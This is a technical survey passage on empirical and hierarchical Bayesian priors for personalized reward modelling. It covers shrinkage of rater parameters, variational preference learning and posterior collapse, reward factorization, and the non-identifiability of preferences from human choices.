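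Raj interprets the losses as the harm shrinkage usually does to people who are truly unusual, and recommends checking the results for minority raters. That check is worthwhile, but it should compare PEBS with separate fits rather than with the shared line. PEBS moves a rater's estimate away from the shared line and toward their own data, which on average helps unusual raters the most. The raters who lose on average are close to the group, so the shared line already suited them and their own noisy ratings make the estimate worse. Unusual raters lose relative to their separate fits. PEBS was no better than separate fits for about 23% of raters, so the check should look in that group for people whose real differences were shrunk away.

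### Other models and other kinds of rating

PEBS reduced the error on both PRISM and PluriHarms with each of three reward models, including one from the Llama family. The results were much less stable on HelpSteer2. That dataset doesn't identify individual raters, so Raj used its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as stand-ins. When the reward models were trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. It reduced the error by 20% with a fourth model, Mistral-Small, but that result was too uncertain to count as a success.

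In the two failures, the reward model's predictions had collapsed into a narrow range, which leaves little information for fitting a slope, though Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures. When the same models were trained to predict verbosity, the gain on coherence was between 42% and 43% for all four. The test is also a poor guide to how PEBS would treat people, because it estimates the variance across "raters" from only five.

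A different failure occurred on MultiPref, where people expressed preferences on a five-point scale. Raj had derived a formula that forecasts the gain from a small pilot sample. For the offsets, the expected reduction in squared error for a rater is

A · A / (A + V),

which is large when raters differ a great deal and their data are precise. The slopes contribute a similar term. On four datasets of other kinds, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gains. For PRISM, the forecast was 8.43% and the gain was 8.58%. (One of the four was an easy test, because its groups had so much data that hardly any shrinkage took place.) On MultiPref, the forecast was 17.96% and the gain was 0.47%.

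The formula assumes normal distributions, and Raj attributes the forecast's error to ratings that aren't normally distributed. A larger pilot sample wouldn't correct this error, because the prior and noise model have the wrong form. A developer can detect the problem by comparing the forecast with the gain on held-out ratings, as Raj did.

### The theorem and the deployed method

PEBS estimates the variance across raters from the same raters whose slopes it then shrinks. Raj's theorem covers a slightly different method, which estimates the variance from a separate set of raters and assumes that the average slope is known. With J raters, it guarantees that

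expected error ≤ (1 + c/J) × (error with the true variance) + a remainder that shrinks exponentially with J.

Separating the raters simplifies the proof because the estimated variance is then independent of the slopes it is applied to. The constant c can be as large as (64/3)(1 + M)², where M is the largest ratio of noise variance to true variance for any rater. Raj puts M at about 4 on PRISM, so c could be as large as 533. Even with 1,394 raters, the first term alone allows an error 38% above the ideal.

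The actual added error seems to be far smaller. Raj simulated the deployed method, including its reuse of the same raters, using variances and numbers of ratings from PRISM. Over 100 simulated datasets, the average squared error of the slopes was about 0.2% above the ideal, and the worst was 1.7% above. With only 100 raters, the average was about 4% above. These figures agree with Morris's formula for the error added by fitting the prior, which also gives 0.2% for 1,394 people with V = A. So reusing the raters can't explain a gain of 8.58%. But the simulation generates its raters from the fitted model, so it can't measure the error caused by a wrong model, which can be much larger, as the MultiPref results showed.

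None of this tests coverage. PEBS gives each rater a single slope and offset without an interval. Raj's confidence intervals, such as 7.59% to 9.42% for the main result on PRISM, are for the average gain over all raters. A developer could calculate a plug-in interval for each rater from A and V_j, and with more than a thousand raters the uncertainty in A would probably make little difference. The greater risk to coverage is that a normal model doesn't allow for ratings that stop at 0 and 100, or for the possibility that some people use only a few points on the scale.

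### Shrinking the baseline in reinforcement learning

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, apply a fitted prior to training language models on problems with checkable answers, the same setting in which Zeng and colleagues used James–Stein shrinkage. Here each problem takes the place of a person, and its unknown quantity is the model's chance of solving it. Both methods modify group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its problem. Zeng and colleagues shrink that average toward the current batch's average, while EBPO shrinks it toward the model's running success rate over all problems so far:

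baseline = (1 − s) × problem average + s × overall average,

s = (σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²),

where G is the number of answers to the problem, σ² is the variance of rewards within a problem and τ² is meant to be the variance of true success rates across problems.

Shrinkage also matters when every answer to a problem fails. Under GRPO, the average reward is then zero, the same as each answer's reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the overall success rate is 50% and s is 0.2, EBPO's baseline is 0.1. Each failed answer scores 0.1 below that, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

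For τ², EBPO uses the raw variance of the problem averages. Han and colleagues don't subtract the sampling noise σ²/G because the result can be negative during training. PEBS sets negative estimates to zero, which can lead to collapse. EBPO avoids this problem, but it shrinks too little because the raw variance is, on average, at least as large as the noise. As a result, s stays at or below about one half even if all the problems are equally hard.

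In the ten-person example, the same choice would set A to 2 instead of 1 and raise the weight on a person's own data from 0.5 to 0.67, the same weight as counting each measurement twice. This reduces accuracy only slightly if the true A is 1. If people hardly differ, with A = 0.1, the expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.30. That loss can be acceptable in a method that needs a stable baseline, but a method that estimates individual preferences from a few answers would lose much of the benefit of the prior.

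Han and colleagues report that EBPO outperformed GRPO by more than 11% when the model gave only eight answers per problem. Their proof that the shrunken baseline has a lower squared error treats the overall mean and variance as known, but EBPO updates both with the current batch before using them on that batch. They argue that the effect of this reuse becomes negligible as training continues, because it is of order 1/T after T steps. However, a running average that gives each new batch so little influence also responds slowly when the model improves. If the success rate rises steadily from 20% to 60%, the running average at the end is only 40%.

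The overall average is also a poor prior for a stream that mixes simple arithmetic with olympiad problems. Han and colleagues therefore propose grouping the training problems by topic or ordering them from easy to hard, much as Lindley and Smith advised for crop varieties.

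## Priors learned by neural networks from preference data

PEBS needs only four fitted numbers to describe how its raters vary, but it can't change which answers the reward model favors. Newer systems use the comparisons to learn which kinds of taste exist and how common each one is. Their fitted priors can contain millions of neural network weights, so they are much harder to inspect than a mean and a variance.

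### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. VPL gives each user a hidden vector z, a list of numbers that summarises their tastes. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. An encoder network takes the user's comparisons, D, and outputs a mean and a variance for each number. These define a normal distribution, q(z | D), that approximates the posterior over z. A decoder network takes a prompt x, an answer y and a value of z, and outputs a reward r(x, y, z). The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

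The prior p(z) is a standard normal distribution, in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1. Ideally, training would choose the decoder that maximises the marginal likelihood,

p(D) = ∫ p(D | z) p(z) dz,

but this integral is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. VPL instead trains both networks to maximise a lower bound:

log p(D) ≥ E_q[log p(D | z)] − KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q make the user's choices probable. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the prior, which measures how far apart they are. The two sides of the inequality differ by the KL divergence between q and the true posterior, so a better encoder tightens the bound. A better decoder raises the marginal likelihood. The encoder's input is the same set of comparisons used in the first term, but this doesn't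 count them twice, because with a perfect encoder q is the exact posterior for that decoder, which counts each comparison once.

That changes if developers weaken the KL penalty. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) defines the objective as the average log-probability of a user's choices minus β times the divergence. For a user with ten comparisons, this matches the bound when β is 0.1, but the paper's experiments use values between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. With a β of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the objective has the same optimum as the bound would have if each of the ten comparisons were counted about 33,000 times. The encoder's variance under such an objective should not be read as a calibrated measure of uncertainty about the user.

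### How a fixed prior becomes a fitted one

VPL's prior on z has no fitted parameters, which might suggest that it isn't empirical Bayes. But z affects predictions only through the decoder, and training fits the decoder to everybody's choices. The ten-person model can be written the same way:

θ_i = m + √A · z_i, with z_i ~ N(0, 1).

The prior on z_i is fixed here too, but fitting m and A still fits the prior on tastes. In VPL, the decoder's weights take the place of m and A, so fitting the decoder fits a prior over reward functions, even though the prior on z remains standard normal. (This is an inference from the equations.) The fitted prior doesn't have to be normal. For example, a decoder that gives one reward function when z is negative and another when z is positive represents two equally large groups of users.

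VPL therefore avoids some of the problems of a normal prior on tastes. But once training ends, it treats the decoder as known, so its posterior is a plug-in posterior.

### Overfitting the marginal likelihood

With few hyperparameters, marginal likelihood provides some protection against overfitting. For normally distributed data with mean zero and covariance matrix K, it is, up to a constant,

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log |K|.

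The first term rewards a prior under which the data are unsurprising, and the second penalises a prior that spreads its probability over many possible datasets. In the ten-person example, these terms are −S/(2(A + 1)) and −5 log(A + 1), where S is the sum of squares.

This protection against overfitting can fail with Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. A Gaussian process has a kernel that specifies how similar a function's values should be at any two inputs, and researchers usually fit a few kernel hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. Deep kernel learning first passes the inputs through a neural network, whose weights become hyperparameters too. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that fitting all of these by marginal likelihood can overfit even more than training an ordinary neural network. Averaging over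 the network's weights, in a fully Bayesian treatment, could avoid the overfitting.

In the ten-person example, suppose a network predicts each person's prior mean from their profile and is flexible enough to match all ten measurements exactly. Then S is 0 and the best value of A is 0. The "prior" has memorised the measurements, noise included, and the plug-in posterior puts all its probability on each person's measured value. Yet the marginal likelihood is about 4,750 times higher than with a shared mean and A = 1, and the complexity penalty is at its minimum. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) describes the same combination of overfitting and apparently low complexity.

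*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) disputes part of the explanation for these failures, namely that only the complexity penalty influences the other hyperparameters once the overall scale of the prior is set to its best value. The data-fit term does become constant at that scale, but the scale itself depends on the fit and enters the penalty. In the ten-person example, the data-fit term is always −5 and the penalty becomes −5 log(S/10), so a better fit still raises the marginal likelihood. Fit and complexity therefore do trade off, but this doesn't stop a sufficiently flexible network from memorising the data.

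None of these experiments used preference data, and VPL maximises only a bound on the marginal likelihood. The experiments still give a reason to test a learned prior on people whose choices were not used in training.

### When every user gets the same reward

In the best-documented failure of VPL, the decoder learns to ignore z, so every user gets the same reward function. Kim and Kim found this failure and call it posterior collapse, a term from earlier work on similar networks. They suggest that noisy feedback makes it hard for the encoder to learn a useful z, while the decoder can predict many choices from the text of the answers alone. Once the decoder ignores z, only the KL penalty still affects the encoder, so even a tiny penalty moves q back to the prior. z is then pure noise, and using it would not improve the decoder's predictions.

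The main tests used simulated users and answers that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. In one dataset, each user cared about either helpfulness or honesty. In a harder one, each user cared about one of four qualities, which were helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 3 × 10⁻⁶. A number in z is active if its posterior mean varies noticeably between users.

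| Method | Accuracy, two types of user | Active numbers in z | Accuracy, four types of user | Active numbers in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 62.6% | | 57.4% | |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Kim and Kim's remedy | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every β tested, both for this model and for a smaller one. With two types, most of the numbers in z were active, but VPL was hardly more accurate than a single reward model. An active z therefore shows that the encoder distinguishes between users, but not that the distinctions help predict their choices.

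To diagnose collapse, Kim and Kim create an opposite user for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair. If the encoder gives both the same distribution, z can't contain information about which answers the user chose. In a run that didn't collapse, the two means had roughly opposite signs and the variances were about equal. Similarly, in the ten-person model, changing a measurement from 2.7 to −2.7 changes the estimate from 1.35 to −1.35 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.71.

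Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, trains the encoder to produce this mirrored pattern. It also replaces the normal posterior with a more flexible distribution, which it builds by comparing the user's data with the swapped version. Finally, it lets z rescale the decoder's representation of each answer. On the dataset with four types of user, the flexible posterior alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, with 11% of the numbers active. Adding the mirroring penalty raised these figures to 62.1% and 94%. The flexible posterior did about as well with rescaling instead of the penalty, so the penalty may not be essential. But the swapped data do seem to help, since replacing the flexible posterior with a standard version that doesn't use them lowered the full method's accuracy from 62.2% to 60.6%.

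Mirroring also assumes that a user's opposite is as plausible as the user. In the ten-person model, this holds only because the group mean is zero. If the mean were 2, someone measured at 3 would have an estimate 0.5 above the mean, while their opposite, measured at −3, would have an estimate 2.5 below it. Most people prefer accurate answers to false ones, so someone who reversed all of a typical user's choices would be very unusual.

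Collapse resembles the earlier case in which the estimated variance of tastes was zero, because a decoder that ignores z acts like the formula for θ_i with √A set to 0. Every user gets the same predicted rewards, and further answers can't change them unless the system is retrained. But a collapsed posterior for z is as wide as the prior, so a developer who looked only at the encoder's variance would conclude that the system was very unsure about each user, even though its predicted rewards don't vary with z.

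The causes also differ. With ten people, zero can be the value of A that best fits the data, because noise can hide real differences. In the simulations with four types of user, the remedy found useful differences in the same data on which VPL collapsed, so the collapse came from VPL's design and training, and there is no reason to expect more users to fix it.

### Learning shared directions of taste

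Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, propose a simpler method, PReF, which has no encoder. It represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions:

r_i(x, y) = Σ_j λ_ij φ_j(x, y).

PReF trains a neural network to learn the shared functions φ_j while fitting the weights λ_ij for the training users. One function might score formality and another brevity. For a new user, PReF freezes the functions and estimates only that user's weights by ordinary logistic regression.

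A penalty on large weights acts as a normal prior centered on zero. Before a new user answers any questions, the predicted reward is therefore zero for every response, whereas the ten-person model would start from the group's average taste. PReF also calculates a region that should contain the user's true weights with a stated probability, but this guarantee treats the shared functions as known. The region can therefore be too small, like the plug-in interval for the eleventh user, even though the new user's answers weren't used to fit those functions.

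In an experiment with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred personalised answers to the original model's answers. PReF won 77% of comparisons after five answers from a user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, while VPL won 78%, 80% and 80%. They also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 choices, and tested the result on 15 more. The personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The shared functions were therefore useful for real people, even though PReF had learned them entirely from simulated users. But the researchers didn't measure whether the stated regions contained users' true weights.

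Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, developed almost the same design and analysed how much data it needs. For a given model, suppose m raters each make n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average loss on these data differs from its loss across the population by at most

(1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

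V_within is the average variance of the loss within a rater's comparisons, and V_between is the variance of the average loss across raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the part of the bound due to V_within. If losses run from 0 to 1, both variances are 0.05, and δ is 5%, a hundred raters with ten comparisons each give a bound of 0.077. Unlimited comparisons from the same hundred raters would lower it only to 0.074, but a thousand raters with one comparison each would lower it to 0.028.

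For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is therefore lowest when each rater makes just one. That can't be the best way to learn a prior over individual tastes, because with one choice per person, the data show how many people prefer each answer but almost nothing about which tastes occur together in the same person. Barreto and colleagues present the result as a guide to the trade-off, and in their simulations accuracy for 500 new users improved with the number of training raters.

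To test whether a system could learn the shared functions without distinguishing between raters, they also trained a single reward model on everyone's choices and then adapted only its last layer to each new user. The adapted model was no more accurate than the unadapted one. The shared functions had apparently lost the differences between people, and a few answers from a new user couldn't restore them.

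### Separating the answers that inform from the answers to predict

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines PReF's shared reward functions with an encoder like VPL's. The method, VRF, divides each user's comparisons into a reference set, from which the encoder infers the user's tastes, and a target set, whose choices the system has to predict. The encoder therefore can't score well by copying the target choices into its description of the user. The model can still overfit at the population level, because the target choices train the shared functions and the prior.

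The encoder turns each reference comparison into a normal distribution and multiplies these distributions, which adds their precisions. This is the correct rule for independent measurements, but it would count ten near-identical comparisons as ten separate pieces of evidence. Each shared reward function has its own learned normal distribution, and the system gives more weight to the functions whose distributions are closer to the product.

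VRF's prior on the hidden vector is an equal mixture of these learned distributions, so it is explicitly fitted. Replacing it with a standard normal prior reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, and by less than two percentage points on two other datasets. Removing the KL penalty gave 93.3% on PersonalLLM, which was better than using the standard normal prior.

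The next table shows accuracy on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, for users who took part in training and for new users.

| Method | Training users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF predicted its training users' preferences well but did worse than a single reward model on new users. This gap could be a sign of overfitting, although having less data from each new user would also contribute. Shrinking a new user's weights toward zero instead of toward the typical user's weights may have widened the gap. A developer who tested only on training users would have judged PReF far too favorably.

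VRF is the only one of these methods with a published calibration test, which compared it only with a single reward model. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. VRF reduced this error from 0.084 to 0.027 on PRISM, and from 0.135 to 0.076 on comparisons of summaries with 100 training examples per user. With 150 examples per user, VRF's error was higher than the single model's (0.122 compared with 0.116), but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

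These figures concern predicted choices, and the predicted probabilities can be calibrated without distinguishing one user from another. If half of all users always choose the brief answer and half never do, predicting 50% for everybody is perfectly calibrated. The test therefore doesn't show that VRF's uncertainty about a particular user's tastes is accurate.

The way VRF adjusts its probabilities makes this doubt more serious. It calculates the average reward gap μ across the shared functions, weighted by the user's weights, and the variance σ² around that average. It then uses

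μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)

in place of μ in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two functions, one with a gap of 4 and the other with a gap of 0. The average gap is 2, which would normally mean an 88% probability, but the variance of 4 reduces this to 78%. That makes sense if the system doesn't know which function describes the user. But the user may really care equally about formality and brevity, and then the calculation treats a mixed taste as uncertainty. More answers from this user would confirm the equal weights without reducing σ². The adjustment always moves probabilities toward 50%, so it could improve the calibration of an overconfident model even if σ² were a poor measure of uncertainty.

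### Priors built from other users' posteriors

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also replaces VPL's fixed prior with a learned mixture. Preference data stay on users' devices, which send only model updates and summary statistics to a central server. In each round, the server sends devices the means and variances of the posteriors from the previous round's participants. Each device combines these posteriors into a prior, learning weights that make the mixture resemble its own posterior.

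This lets a user with little data borrow from similar people, but it also uses the user's own data to choose their prior. The device can choose only among the posteriors it receives, so the prior can't collapse as freely as one fitted to a single measurement. But the algorithm in the paper's main text doesn't remove a device's own earlier posterior from the mixture. If a device took part in two rounds in a row, it could put most of the weight on its own earlier result, much like the assistant that updated each user's profile every night from the previous night's profile.

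In the experiments, each simulated device stored judgements about either helpfulness or harmlessness. A GPT-4o judge then compared the trained model's answers with those of a frozein baseline. On devices left out of training, the judge preferred the full method's answers in 63% of comparisons on helpfulness and 91% on harmlessness, compared with 49% and 75% for VPL with a fixed normal prior. The improvement comes only partly from the new prior, because the method also pushes users toward two distinct clusters, the same number as the groups in the experiment. The paper doesn't report calibration.

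Koo and colleagues attribute VPL's collapse in this setting partly to scarce data, which let the KL penalty dominate. Kim and Kim's results complicate that account. When they gave VPL only two to four comparisons per user instead of the usual amount, the share of active numbers in z rose from zero to 31%, but accuracy remained the same as a single reward model's.

### Adapting without retraining

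A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can also learn to adapt to a new person from examples in its input, without further changes to its weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train one on comparisons from many people, then give it a few comparisons from a new person and have it predict that person's next choice. The network has no explicit prior, but its weights play a similar role because training adapts them to the tastes common among the training users.

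This learned substitute can behave very differently from a prior, whose influence on a Bayesian posterior normally shrinks as a person's data accumulate. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can keep making wrong predictions about some people even with unlimited comparisons from them. The network averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by a matrix learned in training. But the relationship between tastes and average choices is curved, so no fixed matrix can correctly convert average choices back into tastes for everyone.

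Suppose preferences vary only in the strength of a person's taste for brief answers, and all training users have a taste of 1. If a brief choice is coded as 1 and a detailed one as −1, these users' choices average tanh(1/2), or 0.46, and the network learns to multiply the average by 2.16 to recover the taste. A new user with a taste of 4 has an average choice of 0.96, so the network estimates a taste of only 2.09. It predicts that this user will pick the brief answer 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%, and further comparisons won't correct the error.

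The paper presents this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but the proof covers only the simplified network. In the example, logistic regression could recover the taste of 4 from the same choices. However, an experiment with GPT-2, a small standard transformer, suggests that the problem extends beyond the simplified network. On simulated data, GPT-2's accuracy was 92.5% for people like the training users and 69.4% for people with different tastes.

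The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward gap, which removes the curve. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy rose to 87.5% on people with different tastes from the training users and fell slightly, to 90.5%, on people like them.

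The gain was smaller with real people. In a study of 42 participants choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy for participants held out of training rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the network was given 16 earlier choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it was given four. The theory requires averaging the answers of many people with identical tastes to the same question, and a system that serves individuals rarely has such data. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the predicted probabilities became better calibrated.

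## Fitting a model of human error together with the preferences

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that everyone chooses equally reliably. A reward gap of one always gives a 73% chance of picking the better answer, even if the person is tired or in a hurry. Many models therefore multiply the gap by a rationality parameter β, which describes how reliably a person's choices follow their preferences:

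P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the answer they prefer. A system can put priors on the rewards and β and fit both to the same choices. But the choices depend only on the product of β and the reward gap, so they can't determine either one separately.

### One choice rate, many explanations

Suppose someone picks the brief answer 73% of the time. A reward gap of 1 with β = 1 fits this, but so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 2, or a gap of 4 with β = 0.25. All combinations whose product is 1 have the same likelihood, and more choices of the same kind won't change that.

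Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is proportional to the prior wherever the likelihood is flat. If the first explanation was three times as likely as the second beforehand, it is still three times as likely after a million choices. For example, if the logarithms of the gap and of β have independent standard normal priors, even unlimited data leave a 95% interval for the gap of 0.25 to 4. Centering the prior for β on 2 instead of 1 lowers the median estimate of the gap from 1 to 0.71 with the same data.

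A system that fixes β at 1 hides this uncertainty. After 10,000 choices, its 95% interval for the gap is 0.96 to 1.04. If β is really 2, the gap is 0.5, and more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

If the system only has to rank answers for one person, the error is harmless, because doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged. The error matters when the system learns how much people differ. Suppose everyone has a taste of 1 for brief answers, but half choose carefully (β = 2) and half carelessly (β = 0.5). With plenty of data from each person, a system that assumes β = 1 estimates tastes of 2 and 0.5 and fits a prior with a variance of 0.56, when the true variance is zero. A population with equal reliability and different tastes would have produced the same choices. The two explanations have the same marginal likelihood, so neither hierarchical nor empirical Bayes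 can distinguish them from the data.

Reliability can also vary from one comparison to the next. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. In both cases people choose each answer about half the time, and a Bradley–Terry model treats both as small reward gaps. In one of the paper's examples, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People pick A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But when each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first because B wins more often than A.

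Xing proves that if people may also favor some answers by default, for instance because of their format, then any set of rewards can fit any set of choice rates. Without further assumptions, neither a prior nor more data of the same kind can recover the true rewards. Votes on the website Chatbot Arena contain somewhat more circular patterns than chance would produce, and no single score per model can represent such patterns. This is consistent with varying attention, but the votes come from many people and cover many questions, which could also produce these patterns.

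### Learning a prior over demonstrators

The same difficulty arises with demonstrations. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) consider several demonstrators, each with their own reward function and policy (the rule they follow in choosing actions). A joint prior describes which combinations of rewards and policies are likely, and a hyperprior describes uncertainty about that joint prior. They contrast empirical with hierarchical Bayes and adopt the hierarchical version, which keeps a posterior over the possible joint priors.

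In their first model, a demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the total future reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Each demonstrator's β comes from a gamma distribution and their rewards from a Dirichlet distribution, so the rewards in different states are positive and sum to one. The simplest algorithm draws many sets of hyperparameters, and for each set draws rewards and a β for every demonstrator. It then weights each complete draw by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations.

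Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf note that the Dirichlet prior clearly separates the rewards from β. It does so by assumption, because it requires the rewards to sum to one. They can't all be doubled, so β has to account for the overall strength of a person's preferences. Someone who cares only mildly about every outcome will therefore look like someone who acts carelessly.

Their second model drops the exponential formula, which they consider awkward and hard to justify, and puts a prior on how close to optimal the behaviour is. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward function if, from every starting state, it gets within ε of the highest possible total reward. The method first estimates the person's policy from the demonstrations. For each value of ε, it spreads probability over the reward functions for which that policy is ε-optimal, and averages the resulting distributions, weighted by the prior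 on ε.

This prior is easier to interpret, but the model uses the same prior on ε for every policy, so its posterior for how close the person is to optimal equals the prior, however much the person demonstrates. The paper also proves a bound on the error from approximating the posterior with sampled policies. The bound shrinks as the computer samples more policies, but the posterior itself can still be far from the truth.

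In the experiments, simulated demonstrators, each with their own rewards, gave one 50-step demonstration each in randomly generated environments. The hierarchical version of the first model found better policies than a version that assumed one reward function for everybody. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators, while the other version slowly got worse. Pooling therefore helped, but the model had the right form, because the simulated demonstrators obeyed the exponential formula and had rewards drawn from Dirichlet distributions. The experiments measured the quality of the resulting policies and did not test whether the method had recovered β.

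### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

A single β allows only for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, such as underestimating how long a task will take. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore replaces β with a planner, any function that turns a reward function into a policy. (This is a different Armstrong from the one who developed the robust intervals.) The paper assumes the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't help. The system has to explain this behaviour with a planner and a reward function.

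Without further assumptions, any reward function will do, because the planner could ignore it and always produce the observed behaviour. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and point out three explanations that are very short but useless:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
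- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and maximises it perfectly.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and perfectly maximises the penalty.

Each of these three explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function has to reproduce the behaviour, so these three are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs in the true explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. The reversed explanation describes someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants and is bad at getting it in exactly the opposite way.

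The last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove, is that the true explanation is considerably longer than the useless ones. A full account of human irrationality would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the behaviour alone doesn't settle these details. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the true explanation needs 20 more bits than a useless one, the prior odds against it are about a million to one. Observing more behaviour doesn't change these odds, because both explanations predict it perfectly.

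The argument has weak points. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on the unproved last step, and it alone prevents a simplicity prior from distinguishing what people want from what they want to avoid. Fitting the prior to a large population doesn't help, since a prior over planners and rewards has the same marginal likelihood as its mirror image.

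Their poker example shows how this could happen with one decision. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. Both explanations fit the call, even though the goals are opposites here. We could learn more by watching her when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting this behaviour also requires assumptions about how she pursues her goals.

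### Assumptions and tasks with known rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

One candidate assumption is that people are close to optimal. This excludes the person who perfectly maximises a penalty, but it doesn't exclude the other two useless explanations, that the person has no preferences or is rewarded for doing exactly what they do. Any behaviour is optimal under either explanation, so the system also has to restrict the possible rewards. The Dirichlet prior excludes both explanations in their exact form, because it attaches rewards to states instead of actions and makes them sum to one.

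In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged risks. Half of the twelve also made random errors. One method first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. Another learned the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 tasks, starting from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

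The table shows averages over the twelve demonstrators. The first column of figures is the true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The second is how often the system correctly predicted a demonstrator's next action after the walls in the grid had moved.

| How the system modelled planning | Reward collected | Actions predicted |
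|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assumed to be optimal with random errors | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learned with the rewards, without that starting point | 2.6% | 69% |

The method in the last row predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A developer who chose the method that best predicted new behaviour would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards. Starting from an optimal planner raised the reward collected from 2.6% to 86.4% with the same data, so that starting assumption accounted for most of the reward.

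Learning the planner also lowered the reward when the demonstrator really was optimal. An exact planning algorithm then led to 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. But the exact algorithm's result fell to 9% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made random errors, so its advantage depended on having the right model of the person.

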